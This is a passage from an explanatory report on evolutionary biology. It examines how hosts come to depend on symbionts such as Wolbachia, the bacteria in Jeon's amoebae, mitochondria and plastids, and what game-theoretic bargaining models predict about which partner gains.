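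But people had to raise this strain's frequency above the threshold. When infected males are rare, uninfected females rarely mate with one, so incompatibility gives the bacteria almost no advantage. Turelli and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 breeding females, introducing *Wolbachia* in a single female and letting it kill every embryo in incompatible matings. If the infection reduced egg production by 5%, it took over in only 0.2% of simulations. If it raised egg production by 2%, it took over in 6%, compared with 4% for an equally helpful strain that caused no incompatibility. They conclude that many natural infections probably spread at first by helping their hosts.

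The speed at which infections spread in the wild supports this. One strain spread through fruit flies in California and Australia at about 100 kilometres a year, while the mosquito strain that reduces its hosts' fitness spreads at about 100 metres a year. A few infected flies that travelled long distances, often with human help, must have started new outbreaks. A strain that spreads only once it infects a threshold share of the population could hardly do that.

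### Who gains from the killing?

When an infected male's sperm kill an uninfected female's eggs, the benefit goes to the *Wolbachia* in all the infected females nearby, whose offspring face less competition, and not to the bacteria inside the male. A mutant strain that stopped making the toxin but kept the antidote would do just as well as the strain that kills, because females carrying it would still be safe from other males' sperm.

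Within a population, then, selection among compatible strains favours the strain whose female carriers produce the most infected offspring, whether or not it causes incompatibility. Turelli and colleagues point out that *Wolbachia* lineages regularly lose the genes for incompatibility but usually keep the genes that protect against it. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, note that theory predicts a shift towards weaker incompatibility. They also question the word "manipulation", because researchers often assume harm to hosts without demonstrating it.

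Turelli and colleagues argue that incompatibility is so common because it helps *Wolbachia* move between species. Even if mothers fail to infect 5% of their eggs, a 22% reduction in egg hatch from incompatibility is enough to keep a helpful strain in at least 80% of hosts. The best-studied strains without incompatibility rarely infect more than 40% of hosts. A more common strain has more chances to reach a new species through hybrids, parasitic wasps or shared food plants. It also survives longer if conditions change and the infection becomes harmful. Closely related *Wolbachia* reached at least eight fruit fly species within about 15,000 years, although those species belong to a group that began to diverge about 25 million years ago.

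This gives *Wolbachia* lineages something like an outside option, which *Buchnera* lacks. It doesn't help the bacteria in any particular insect get better terms, because they cannot leave when conditions are poor.

The bacteria may not be the main beneficiary of incompatibility. The genes for it lie in DNA that seems to come from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and they can move between *Wolbachia* strains. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) suggests that *Wolbachia* may itself be the victim of a dependence on the phage.

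### Hosts that came to need an infection

*Wolbachia* harms uninfected hosts through incompatibility, but most of its insect hosts can live and reproduce without it. The small wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae, is an exception. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, found *Wolbachia* in every wasp they tested from 13 populations. When they removed the bacteria with antibiotics, females produced no mature eggs, although their size and activity were normal. Cured males were fertile. The same treatment did not stop egg production in a related wasp that has no *Wolbachia*, so the drug is unlikely to have caused the sterility.

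*A. tabida* carries three strains of *Wolbachia*. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues used low doses of antibiotic to remove some strains and leave others (*Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, 2004). Females with only the strain *w*Atab3 produced about 255 eggs, as many as females with all three. Females from every line produced none once they had lost all their *Wolbachia*. The other two strains were not needed for egg production, but both caused incompatibility that killed about 78% of the daughters in affected matings.

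The wasp's ancestors must have been able to make eggs before they acquired *w*Atab3, so the bacterium did not give them that ability. Dedeine and colleagues discuss three ways the wasp could have come to need the bacterium.

- The bacterium may leave a toxin in all of the mother's eggs and neutralise it only in daughters that inherit the bacterium. Daughters without it would be sterile.
- The bacterium may have performed some step in egg production that the wasp already performed. The wasp's own gene could then decay without harm. In fruit flies, *Wolbachia* can restore egg production in females with certain faults in a gene that controls sex, which shows that this kind of substitution is possible.
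- The bacterium may have disturbed egg production, and the wasp may have evolved a correction. Without the bacterium, the correction itself would do the damage.

Sullivan describes evidence that would fit the last explanation. Insect ovaries normally destroy some of their own cells, and in cured *A. tabida* this destruction increases sharply. If *Wolbachia* suppresses cell death, a wasp that evolved to compensate would have too much cell death once cured. The wasp's need for *Wolbachia* also varies between populations. *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* reports that cured females from a French strain make no eggs, while those from a Canadian strain make a few that fail to develop.

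None of the three explanations requires *w*Atab3 to have improved the wasp, and none explains how it became common. A strain that only made its host's uninfected daughters sterile would not spread by itself, because infected mothers would sometimes have sterile daughters and uninfected mothers would not. Dedeine and colleagues suggest that *w*Atab3 may have spread alongside the strains that cause incompatibility, or may once have caused it too. It could also have increased egg production at first. If it spread through incompatibility, it became common by harming uninfected wasps, and the wasps came to need it only afterwards.

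### Jeon's amoebae

In the best-known laboratory case, amoebae came to need the bacteria infecting them within five years. The biologist Kwang Jeon kept a culture that rod-shaped bacteria had infected by chance. At first, the infected amoebae were small, grew slowly and starved easily, and some died. Five years later they grew normally, although they contained as many bacteria as before.

Jeon then exchanged nuclei between amoebae. Sørensen and colleagues explain that a nucleus from the infected line could no longer survive in a cell without the bacteria. The amoebae themselves had therefore changed, since milder bacteria alone would not explain this result. Sullivan's probable explanation is that the infection suppressed an amoeba gene for an essential enzyme, so the amoeba now relied on the bacteria for that enzyme.

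Castelli and colleagues interpret the experiments differently. A minority of the nuclear transplants survived, which they would not expect if the amoebae absolutely needed the bacteria. When researchers moved the bacteria into fresh amoebae, the new hosts also became sick, recovered and came to need the bacteria. Castelli and colleagues infer that the bacteria actively cause the dependence, perhaps with a protein that enters the amoeba's nucleus and alters gene activity.

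The repeated transfers are good evidence that this bacterium reliably produces dependence. They don't rule out adaptation by the host, since different amoebae might adapt to the same infection in the same way. In either case, amoebae that had lived well without the bacterium came to need it, even though it made them ill at first.

### Toxins that outlast their source

Castelli and colleagues compare these symbionts to plasmids, small rings of DNA in bacteria that are copied separately from the chromosome. Many plasmids carry a pair of genes, one for a long-lived toxin and one for an antitoxin that breaks down quickly. A cell with the plasmid keeps making antitoxin. If a daughter cell does not inherit the plasmid, its remaining antitoxin breaks down before the toxin does, and the toxin kills the cell. The plasmid can therefore persist without benefiting the cell.

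Some bacteria in *Paramecium* have a similar but less direct effect. *Caedibacter* and *Caedimonas* produce tightly coiled ribbons of protein, and infected hosts release some of these bacteria into the water. If a *Paramecium* without the symbiont eats one, the ribbon unrolls in its digestive fluid and releases a toxin that kills the *Paramecium*. Infected cells are apparently immune. A *Paramecium* that loses its bacteria probably has infected sister cells nearby, so it is likely to eat one of their released bacteria soon.

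The usual interpretation is that the bacteria help their hosts by killing competitors. Castelli and colleagues accept this benefit but think it may have come later, and that the killing may originally have served to stop hosts from losing the bacteria.

Another single-celled organism, *Bodo saltans*, dies when antibiotics suppress its bacterium. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* identifies several likely toxin–antitoxin systems in that bacterium. These systems could plausibly cause the dependence, but a host would also die if it lost a bacterium that supplied essential nutrients.

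Castelli and colleagues propose a test in which researchers remove the symbiont and follow the surviving hosts over time. If the hosts have lost a real benefit, they should stay worse off. If a toxin is responsible and some hosts escape it, the population should decline and then recover. The test works only if the toxin sometimes fails, because a population that dies out looks the same in both cases.

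### Missing benefits or addiction?

Sullivan, Hammer, and Castelli and colleagues all use the language of addiction, but they disagree about what makes the host need its symbiont. Sullivan emphasizes symbionts that become part of basic processes in the host. Leafhopper embryos without their bacteria fail to form abdominal segments. In the worms that cause river blindness and related diseases, embryos without *Wolbachia* fail to form a proper front-to-back axis. Insects and worms could surely build bodies before they acquired these bacteria. Sullivan compares many obligate symbionts to "a big-box store locating in a town", which displaces what was there and leaves people dependent on it, and suggests such cases may be the rule.

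In this report, evolved dependence means what Hammer (2024), in *Why do hosts malfunction without microbes?*, calls evolutionary addiction, in which a host trait comes to need microbes without having been improved by them. This can happen because the host adjusts to the microbe's constant presence, or because it loses a function that the microbe also performs. Castelli and colleagues use "addictive manipulation" only for cases in which the symbiont causes the dependence directly, without requiring a change in the host's genes.

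| Why the host fails without its symbiont | Example | How a host lineage might escape |
|---|---|---|
| It loses a benefit it cannot produce itself | Nitrogen from rhizobia | Find another source |
| Its own genes have changed around the symbiont | Jeon's amoebae, on Sullivan's account | Reverse or bypass those changes |
| A toxin acts once the antidote is gone | Killer bacteria in *Paramecium* | Evolve resistance |

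Whether hosts can recover from evolved dependence is unsettled. According to a publisher's release, *Some hosts have an 'evolutionary addiction' to their microbiome, researcher argues* (2023), Hammer thinks a plant is very unlikely to adapt to losing its rhizobia because no plant has ever fixed nitrogen by itself. A host that once performed a function alone might have a better chance of regaining it. Dedeine and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect that *A. tabida* could escape a toxin by evolving resistance, but think its dependence is probably permanent if its own genes have changed.

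How badly a host needs its symbiont probably matters as much as how the need arose. A French *A. tabida* cured of its symbiont, like an aphid without *Buchnera*, leaves no descendants that could evolve to do without it. A host that only reproduced poorly after the loss could leave descendants that gradually recovered.

### Which hosts become dependent?

In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) looked for general patterns in 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. They collected experiments in which researchers had removed a symbiont and measured the effect on host traits such as survival, size or number of offspring. They judged a host to be more dependent if these measures dropped further.

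On average, hosts lost 52% of their fitness without a vertically transmitted symbiont and 21% without a horizontally transmitted one. They lost 43% without a symbiont that provided nutrients and 28% without one that provided defence. Hosts depended most on nutritional symbionts that mothers passed to their offspring, losing 61% of their fitness without them. Among 54 partnerships of known age, hosts in older partnerships were not significantly more dependent.

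There are exceptions in both directions. Giant tubeworms cannot live without their bacteria, but each generation picks them up from seawater. Aphids inherit the defensive bacterium *Regiella* very reliably but suffer no appreciable loss without it. The loss is hard to measure for defensive symbionts because it depends on which enemies the experimenters include.

The pattern is consistent with hosts evolving to depend on their symbionts, because hosts that inherit the same symbiont in every generation have time to adapt to it. It could also have a simpler explanation, that inherited nutritional symbionts provide larger benefits. Hosts would lose fitness after removal in either case, so the loss can't show which explanation is right. Fisher and colleagues also left out strains known mainly for manipulating reproduction, so their results provide little evidence about whether hosts come to depend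 on symbionts that harm them at first.

Hosts tend to depend most on the symbionts that have the least chance of leaving, which is important for bargaining power. Fisher and colleagues found a related pattern in which vertically transmitted symbionts have smaller genomes. The features that make a host dependent therefore tend to occur with those that leave a symbiont without an outside option.

### When hosts fight back

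The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* carries a male-killing strain of *Wolbachia*. In Samoa in 2001, 99% of females were infected and there was one male for every 100 females. Historical records suggest that this had lasted for more than a century, or about 400 butterfly generations. By 2006 the sexes were nearly equal in number. *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts* describes how a host gene that suppressed the killing had spread in fewer than ten generations, a change that Sylvain Charlat and colleagues reported in 2007. Lacewings also evolved suppression of a different male-killing bacterium, *Spiroplasma*, over a few years.

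The shortage of males explains the speed. Every butterfly has one father and one mother, so when there are 100 females per male, the average male has 100 times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that allows a mother's sons to survive therefore gives her far more grandchildren. *The Evolution of Sex Ratio Distorter Suppression* traces this argument to the biologist Ronald Fisher, who noted in 1930 that selection to restore the balance grows stronger as the sex ratio becomes more uneven. A more successful male killer therefore creates stronger selection for hosts that can stop it.

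However, strong selection cannot act until a suitable mutation is present. Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019) report in *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* that male killing lasted 800 to 1,000 generations in several populations before suppression evolved. They tested whether the delay arose because suppression needed several mutations, and traced suppression to a single region of the genome. Hornett, Charlat and colleagues (2006) had already found in *Evolution of Male-Killer Suppression in a Natural Population* that infected males in Southeast Asia commonly survived, and that a single copy of the suppressor was enough to save them. The title of *Fifty-Year Trend Towards Suppression of Wolbachia-Induced Male-Killing by Its Butterfly Host* indicates that the change took decades elsewhere.

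*Wolbachia* persisted after the butterflies suppressed its killing of males. *The joint evolutionary histories of Wolbachia and mitochondria in Hypolimnas bolina* describes how the same strain causes cytoplasmic incompatibility once infected sons survive. These males effectively sterilise the uninfected females they mate with, which keeps the infection common and puts a lineage that loses *Wolbachia* at a disadvantage.

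Hosts may also be able to weaken incompatibility. An infected male has more surviving offspring if his sperm do less damage to uninfected females' eggs, so a host gene with this effect can spread. In the simulations in *Life and Death of an Influential Passenger*, such genes could drive *Wolbachia* extinct if they reduced incompatibility below a threshold that depends on how reliably mothers pass the bacteria on.

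### Bargaining power or a penalty for leaving?

In the bargaining model, a symbiont can increase its share by harming hosts that lack it, because the harm lowers the host's outside option. In the earlier example, the symbiont's Nash share was only 5 out of 100 because the host could get 90 without it. If a toxin reduced the host's alternative to 40, the symbiont's share would rise to 30.

To get the larger share, though, the symbiont would have to take more from the host and still outcompete rival symbionts that take less. *Wolbachia* mostly can't do this. Even if every wasp needs *w*Atab3, a variant of *w*Atab3 that takes more competes with other variants that meet the wasps' need equally well, and it loses to them if it reduces the number of infected daughters. The wasps' dependence keeps the strain from disappearing, but a more helpful variant can still replace any one variant within it.

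Male killing comes closer to real influence because the bacteria can benefit through the surviving daughters even while the host loses its sons. But it also provokes stronger resistance than any other distortion.

Incompatibility loses its effect when every host carries a compatible strain, because there are no uninfected eggs left to kill. The killer bacteria of *Paramecium* likewise lose their advantage once all nearby cells are immune. If mothers sometimes fail to pass on *Wolbachia*, a few uninfected hosts keep appearing and incompatibility continues to remove them. This can maintain a harmful infection, as it has in the released mosquitoes. But selection among the bacteria no longer preserves the toxin, so a strain that has lost it can take over. Nothing then prevents a harmful infection from declining.

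Evolved dependence lasts longer because it doesn't need uninfected victims. A cured *A. tabida* female would be sterile even if every other wasp carried *w*Atab3. This dependence makes the bacterium secure because mothers pass it to their offspring, but maternal inheritance also favours variants that help females reproduce. Turelli and colleagues note that researchers have observed *Wolbachia* evolving in that direction within decades.

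## How much power do mitochondria and plastids still have?

Mitochondria release usable energy from food, and plastids, which include the green chloroplasts of plants, carry out photosynthesis. Both are organelles, specialised structures inside a cell, and descend from free-living bacteria. Almost all eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, have mitochondria in some form. Hosts depend on mitochondria more widely than on any other former symbiont.

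*What's in a name?* (Gruber, 2019) proposes that a symbiont becomes an organelle when it can no longer exchange genes or form new species independently of its host. By that standard, a mitochondrion belongs to the same species as the cell around it. It can still have separate evolutionary interests because it retains some DNA, which in most animals and plants passes only from mother to offspring, while nuclear genes pass through both parents. A mutation can therefore help mitochondrial genes spread while harming nuclear ones.

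### Captives, parasites or trading partners?

The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had mitochondria about 1.8 billion years ago, according to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024). No known species preserves an earlier stage of the partnership, so biologists must infer how it began. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* notes that current theories differ on which microbes took part and when. In all of them, mitochondria descend from a group of bacteria called Alphaproteobacteria.

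In some theories, the bacterium and its future host lived side by side, and each fed on substances that the other released, as many microbes do today. In others, the bacterium was a parasite that invaded the host, or prey that the host swallowed and kept alive. Storing live prey can benefit the host if food is often scarce.

*Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* favours exploitation, by one side or the other, over trade. It argues that some endosymbioses are known to have evolved from exploitation, but none from an exchange of nutrients. However, biologists know of very few symbionts inside cells that lack a nucleus, so the absence of known examples is only weak evidence against trade. The captive theory also has a difficulty, because only eukaryotes seem able to swallow other cells, and the host may not have been a eukaryote yet. The review concedes that none of the theories has direct evidence.

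It also describes how the host came to control the symbiont's main product. Mitochondria make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and export it through a protein in their membrane. This protein most likely evolved in the host after the bacterium was already inside. If it had evolved in the bacterium instead, cheaters that closed it and kept their ATP could have spread.

If this account is right, the mitochondrion lost much of its ability to withhold ATP, the product that makes it necessary. Energy also probably wasn't the original benefit to the host, because at first the host could not have tapped the bacterium's ATP in this way.

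### How the organelles lost their autonomy

The bacterial ancestors of mitochondria and plastids each had around 5,000 genes, according to *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content*. The table combines gene counts from Butenko and colleagues, *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024), and *Connecting Species-Specific Extents of Genome Reduction in Mitochondria and Plastids*.

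| Organelle genome | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| Mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes | at least 69 |
| Mitochondria of some jakobids, a group of single-celled organisms | about 67 |
| Mitochondria of most animals, including humans | 13 |
| Mitochondria of *Chromera velia*, a single-celled organism that lives in corals | 2 |
| Plastids of some red algae | about 200 |
| Plastids of some parasitic plants | dozens |

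Some of the missing genes disappeared because the host's genes already did the same work. Others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks open, fragments of its DNA can enter the nucleus and join a chromosome, which happens often even in humans. But the new copy does nothing useful until it acquires a DNA sequence that switches it on. Its protein usually needs a tag that directs it to the mitochondrion, where it has to cross the membranes and fit into place. Once the new copy works, the cell has two usable copies of the gene and can survive losing either. Losing the mitochondrial copy is practically irreversible, because working genes almost never move from the nucleus to the organelle.

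Losing the organelle's copy of a gene can save energy, because a cell often maintains hundreds or thousands of organelle genomes. In many species, mitochondrial genes also mutate faster than nuclear ones, and without recombination they can accumulate harmful mutations irreversibly, a process called Muller's ratchet. Butenko and colleagues caution that escaping mutations does not directly benefit the individual in which a gene moves. The move may even be slightly harmful at first, and could then spread only by genetic drift.

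Cells now make more than 95% of their mitochondrial proteins outside the mitochondrion and import them, according to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*. This import may have begun as a means of control. Gruber describes the biologist Eva Nowack's argument that hosts first sent their own proteins into symbionts to influence them, and that only then could the symbionts safely lose the corresponding genes. Pea aphids may be at an early stage of this process. They send *Buchnera* a protein made from a gene that an ancestor acquired from another bacterium.

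Hosts also control how organelles multiply. Mitochondria and plastids divide in coordination with the host cell, using proteins encoded by nuclear genes. Many cells also digest faulty mitochondria.

A similar integration happened more recently in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. The alga contains a structure that converts nitrogen gas into a usable form. Biologists had regarded this structure as a symbiotic bacterium, but in 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues found that it imports proteins that the alga makes and divides in step with the alga's other organelles. They described it as an organelle and named it the nitroplast. Although the alga depends on it for nitrogen, the nitroplast has come under the same kinds of control as mitochondria.

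### Why some genes stayed

Since 1993, the biochemist John Allen has argued that organelles keep genes because they need local control of their energy machinery. In mitochondria and chloroplasts, electrons pass along a chain of protein complexes. If there is too little of one complex, electrons back up and can produce reactive oxygen compounds that damage the cell.

In *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*, Allen (2026) imagines a plant cell with 100 chloroplasts and no chloroplast genes. One chloroplast runs short of the photosystem I complex. The nucleus can produce more photosystem I proteins but cannot deliver them only to that chloroplast, so the other 99 end up with too much. A chloroplast with its own genes for parts of each complex can correct the shortage without disturbing the other chloroplasts.

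Experiments support the idea that chloroplasts regulate themselves this way. Isolated pea chloroplasts, with no nucleus present, made different proteins when researchers chemically changed the flow of electrons. In chloroplasts from mustard seedlings, light that mainly drives photosystem II switched on genes for photosystem I, which restores the balance between the two. But chloroplasts might regulate these genes locally only because the genes happen to be there. The thought experiment also doesn't explain why algae with a single chloroplast retain chloroplast genes, since the nucleus could supply that chloroplast without affecting any others. These algae might keep the genes because a local response is faster.

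The main rival hypothesis is that some proteins are hard to import. Many of the proteins that organelles still make are hydrophobic (they repel water) and sit inside membranes. When researchers made human cells produce such proteins from nuclear genes, most went to the wrong membranes. Butenko and colleagues report that two human genes moved to the nucleus could sometimes make up for a faulty mitochondrial copy, but six others failed. Yeast cells survived with several relocated genes, though researchers first had to make some of the proteins less hydrophobic, and all the strains had defects.

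Giannakis, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies universal features shaping organelle gene retention*, compared many hypotheses using 10,328 mitochondrial and 5,176 plastid genomes. They scored each gene by how many others a lineage had typically lost before losing that one. The best predictors of a high score were a hydrophobic protein and DNA rich in the bases G and C, which may make a gene more stable. A model fitted to half of the genes predicted the scores of the other half with a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. A model fitted only to plastid genes predicted the mitochondrial scores about equally well. Johnston (2024), in *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model*, extends the approach to the nitroplast.

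These results don't refute Allen's hypothesis. Giannakis and colleagues also found that organelles tend to retain genes for proteins that bind most strongly to the rest of their complex. Such proteins probably influence how the complex assembles, so making them locally would help an organelle regulate itself. Butenko and colleagues conclude that each hypothesis explains only some cases. Organelles retain some genes for proteins that are not hydrophobic, and some for proteins that have no direct role in moving electrons.

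Neither hypothesis explains why related species differ so much or why lineages seem to lose many genes in bursts. Butenko and colleagues suggest that bursts occur when a population is small and its mitochondria mutate quickly, because drift can then fix several slightly harmful transfers in a row.

If Allen is right, the remaining genes give an organelle some control over its own machinery, but the whole cell benefits from that control. If protein import is the obstacle, the genes stayed only because they were difficult to move. Neither explanation would mean organelles got better terms from their hosts. Still, the mitochondrial genome can acquire mutations that benefit mitochondria at the expense of the nucleus.

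### Male sterility in plants

The clearest cases are in flowering plants. Most are hermaphrodites that make both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. Biologists call this inability to make pollen cytoplasmic male sterility. *Selfish genetic elements* credits the botanist Dan Lewis with one of the earliest clear statements of this conflict.

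Suppose a normal plant makes 100 seeds and a male-sterile one makes 110, and there is always enough pollen to fertilise every seed. Each pollen-producing plant then fathers more seeds as fewer plants make pollen.

| Share of plants that are male-sterile | Seeds that inherit its mitochondria: sterile plant / normal plant | Seeds that inherit its nuclear genes: sterile plant / normal plant |
|---|---|---|
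| Almost none | 110 / 100 | 110 / 200 |
| 50% | 110 / 100 | 110 / 310 |
| 90% | 110 / 100 | 110 / 1,190 |

The mitochondria of sterile plants always do 10% better than those of fertile plants, but the nuclear genes of sterile plants always do worse, by a margin that grows as sterility spreads. A nuclear gene that restores pollen would therefore gain a growing advantage, much as a suppressor of male killing does in butterflies. If pollen became too scarce to fertilise all the seeds, the mitochondria of sterile plants would lose some of their advantage.

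The mitochondrial genes that cause sterility are often new combinations of pieces of normal genes and unrelated DNA, according to *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus*. Plants have repeatedly evolved nuclear "restorer" genes that counteract them. Most known restorers each make a protein that enters the mitochondria and silences a specific sterility gene. *In vivo functional analysis of a nuclear restorer PPR protein* compares this to an arms race that has apparently lasted for much of the history of flowering plants. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Chicken or egg?*, also consider a "pre-adaptation" model, in which suitable restorers were already present.

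A mitochondrial sterility gene and its restorer can both spread to every plant in a population. All the plants then make pollen, which hides the conflict. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that the sterility reappears only when these plants cross with a population that lacks the restorer. Counts of male-sterile plants therefore understate how often mitochondria have evolved the ability to cause male sterility.

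Cytoplasmic male sterility is influence in the full sense, because it changes how the plant reproduces and helps the mitochondria responsible leave more descendants. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* traces such conflicts to maternal inheritance, which mitochondria and *Wolbachia* share. The mitochondria don't gain this influence by withholding energy, and it doesn't depend on the plant's need for them. *Wolbachia* can distort reproduction even in insects that live well without it.

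A plant needs its mitochondria and cannot get rid of them, which may still limit how it can respond. For example, *Mutations in nuclear genes encoding mitochondrial ribosome proteins restore pollen fertility* describes maize plants with one type of male sterility that regained working pollen through mutations in nuclear genes that mitochondria need to make proteins. Seeds with two copies of such a mutation die. Restorers that silence only the sterility gene should avoid most of this harm, which may be why they are so common.

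### Mutations that harm only males

Because male animals generally don't pass on their mitochondria, selection can't directly remove mitochondrial mutations that harm only males. Biologists call the expected build-up of these mutations "mother's curse". Researchers have found mitochondrial variants that sterilise male fruit flies, and *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* reports widespread effects in these flies.

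The evidence from other animals is patchier. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* reports support for mother's curse in seed beetles, copepods, birds, hares, mice and humans, but also contradictory results in many of the same groups. Almost all of these species have sex chromosomes, which can cause effects that are hard to tell apart from mother's curse. *Temperature-Sensitive Reproduction and the Physiological and Evolutionary Potential for Mother's Curse* reports only sparse evidence that mitochondrial disease mutations affect men more than women.

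Nuclear genes can also evolve to compensate for the harm. In some fruit flies they hide it completely, just as restorers do in plants.

Mother's curse gives mitochondria influence only if the mutation helps females reproduce, because the mitochondria then gain at the males' expense. A mutation that has no effect on females may still become common by drift, but it is then only a constraint.

### The role of mitochondria in cell death

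Mitochondria can also help kill the cells they live in, which might look like a powerful threat. When an animal cell is damaged or no longer needed, its mitochondria may release cytochrome c, a protein that helps activate the enzymes that dismantle the cell.

Nuclear genes encode cytochrome c, which can trigger cell death when mitochondria release it, and the main proteins that control its release. Most animals' mitochondrial genomes encode 13 proteins, all of them parts of the energy machinery. The animal also benefits from losing damaged cells. The mitochondria inside a dying cell die with it, though most body cells would not have passed their mitochondria to the next generation anyway.

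Mitochondria take part in cell death, but this counts as influence only if some mitochondrial variants leave more descendants because of how they kill or spare cells. Taking part doesn't by itself establish that.

### Hosts that lost mitochondria or replaced plastids

Some hosts have kept the organelle but lost its genome. In 2020, Dayana Yahalomi and colleagues reported that *Henneguya salminicola*, a relative of jellyfish that parasitises salmon, has mitochondria with no DNA. Several single-celled parasites that live without oxygen, including *Giardia*, have also lost their mitochondrial DNA but keep remnants of the organelle. Butenko and colleagues know of no eukaryote that respires with oxygen and lacks a mitochondrial genome, and they think one reported exception is probably an error. Hosts seem able to lose the genome only once they no longer need mitochondria for respiration, although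 some mitochondria that work without oxygen still have DNA.

In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has lost its mitochondria entirely. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes how they searched its genome for genes linked to mitochondria and found none. Biologists had not seen mitochondria in it under electron microscopes either, but they had often overlooked very reduced ones in other species.

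Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, repeated the search in *Monocercomonoides* and two of its relatives. They found no convincing mitochondrial gene in any of the three. The same methods recovered 10 of the 11 known parts of the protein import machinery in free-living relatives that still have reduced mitochondria, so they would probably have detected mitochondrial genes in the three species if there were any. Novák and colleagues infer that a common ancestor of the three lost its mitochondria about 100 million years ago.

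This ancestor had already replaced the function that made mitochondria hardest to lose. Many proteins need small clusters of iron and sulfur atoms, which mitochondria normally help make. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* notes that this is the only biosynthetic function found in every reduced mitochondrion examined so far. But *Monocercomonoides* makes the clusters with a different set of proteins, whose genes an ancestor acquired from bacteria. Its free-living relatives have these genes too, so the lineage acquired them before it lost the mitochondrion.

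In the free-living relatives, the organelle's only remaining essential function seems to be supplying chemical groups for recycling methionine, an amino acid. *Monocercomonoides* and the other two gut-dwelling species have lost that recycling pathway. Novák and colleagues suggest that moving into animal guts may have made the pathway unnecessary, which would have removed the last reason to keep the organelle.

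The host could therefore lose its mitochondria without acquiring a new symbiont to replace them. Apparently, it needed only a few bacterial genes and a change in its way of life. In the bargaining model, the genes gave the host an outside option for one function, and life in the gut reduced its need for another.

Hosts can also replace plastids. Dinoflagellates are single-celled organisms, many of them plankton, and most photosynthetic ones have a plastid with a distinctive pigment called peridinin. Gruber notes that some groups contain other algae instead of this plastid, or in addition to it. Where both are present, the host could replace the plastid gradually, as adelgids seem to have done with their bacteria.

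## What do models say about which partner gives way?

Models of how hosts and symbionts evolve together produce conflicting results. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found that the symbiont ends up helping as much as it can and gets almost nothing back. Lynch and colleagues (July 2026) found that the symbiont usually ends up exploiting the host. The results differ mainly because Frean and Abraham let the host reward each symbiont for what it contributes, while Lynch and colleagues do not.

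### A host that pays as little as it can

Frean and Abraham start with one host and one symbiont. The symbiont helps the host to a degree *s*, which runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much as it can give). The host helps the symbiont to a degree *h* on the same scale. If a full unit of help costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver, the payoffs are

symbiont: *bh* − *cs*

host: *bs* − *ch*

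If *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, and both partners help fully, each gets 4 − 1 = 3. But either would do better by taking help and giving none, and if neither helps, both get nothing. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The host can get around the problem by making its help depend on the symbiont's. Suppose it gives *H*₀ to a symbiont that does nothing, *H*₁ to one that helps fully, and amounts in between in proportion:

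*h* = *H*₀ + (*H*₁ − *H*₀)*s*

For each extra unit of help, the symbiont pays *c* and gets back *b*(*H*₁ − *H*₀). Helping more is therefore worthwhile whenever

*H*₁ − *H*₀ > *c*/*b*

Here *c*/*b* is 0.25. A symbiont that adapts quickly will end up helping fully if the gap between *H*₁ and *H*₀ is larger than that, and giving nothing if it is smaller. A fully cooperative symbiont is worth 4 to the host whether the gap is 0.26 or 1, so the host does best by giving nothing to a symbiont that doesn't help and just over 0.25 to one that helps fully. Frean and Abraham call such a host a miser. The table assumes that the host gives nothing to a symbiont that doesn't help.

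| Host's help to a fully helpful symbiont | What the symbiont ends up giving | Host's payoff | Symbiont's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| just over 0.25 (miser) | full help | about 3.75 | just above 0 |
| 0.5 | full help | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | full help | 3 | 3 |

When a host switches from tit-for-tat to miserliness, it gains 0.75 and its symbiont loses 3. Nash's bargaining rule would give each partner 3, because neither gets anything alone. The symbiont does much worse in this model, and gains nothing from being the host's only source of help, because it always adapts to whatever the host offers instead of holding out for more.

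The symbiont does worse when helping the host takes less from it. If helping took only 0.1, the host could secure full help by giving just over 0.025 in return.

### The simulation, and what breaks the result

Frean and Abraham then simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, all starting with random strategies. Symbionts competed with others in the same host, and hosts competed with each other. A slightly mutated copy of the winner replaced the loser of each contest. At least 25 symbiont generations passed for each host replacement. Every new host started with random symbionts, as if it had picked them up from the environment.

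Miserly hosts took over, and most symbionts came to help almost unconditionally. After about 20 host generations, the average symbiont's payoff stayed below a tenth of the average host's. Occasionally a mutation made a host so stingy that its symbionts stopped helping, and it lost out to other hosts.

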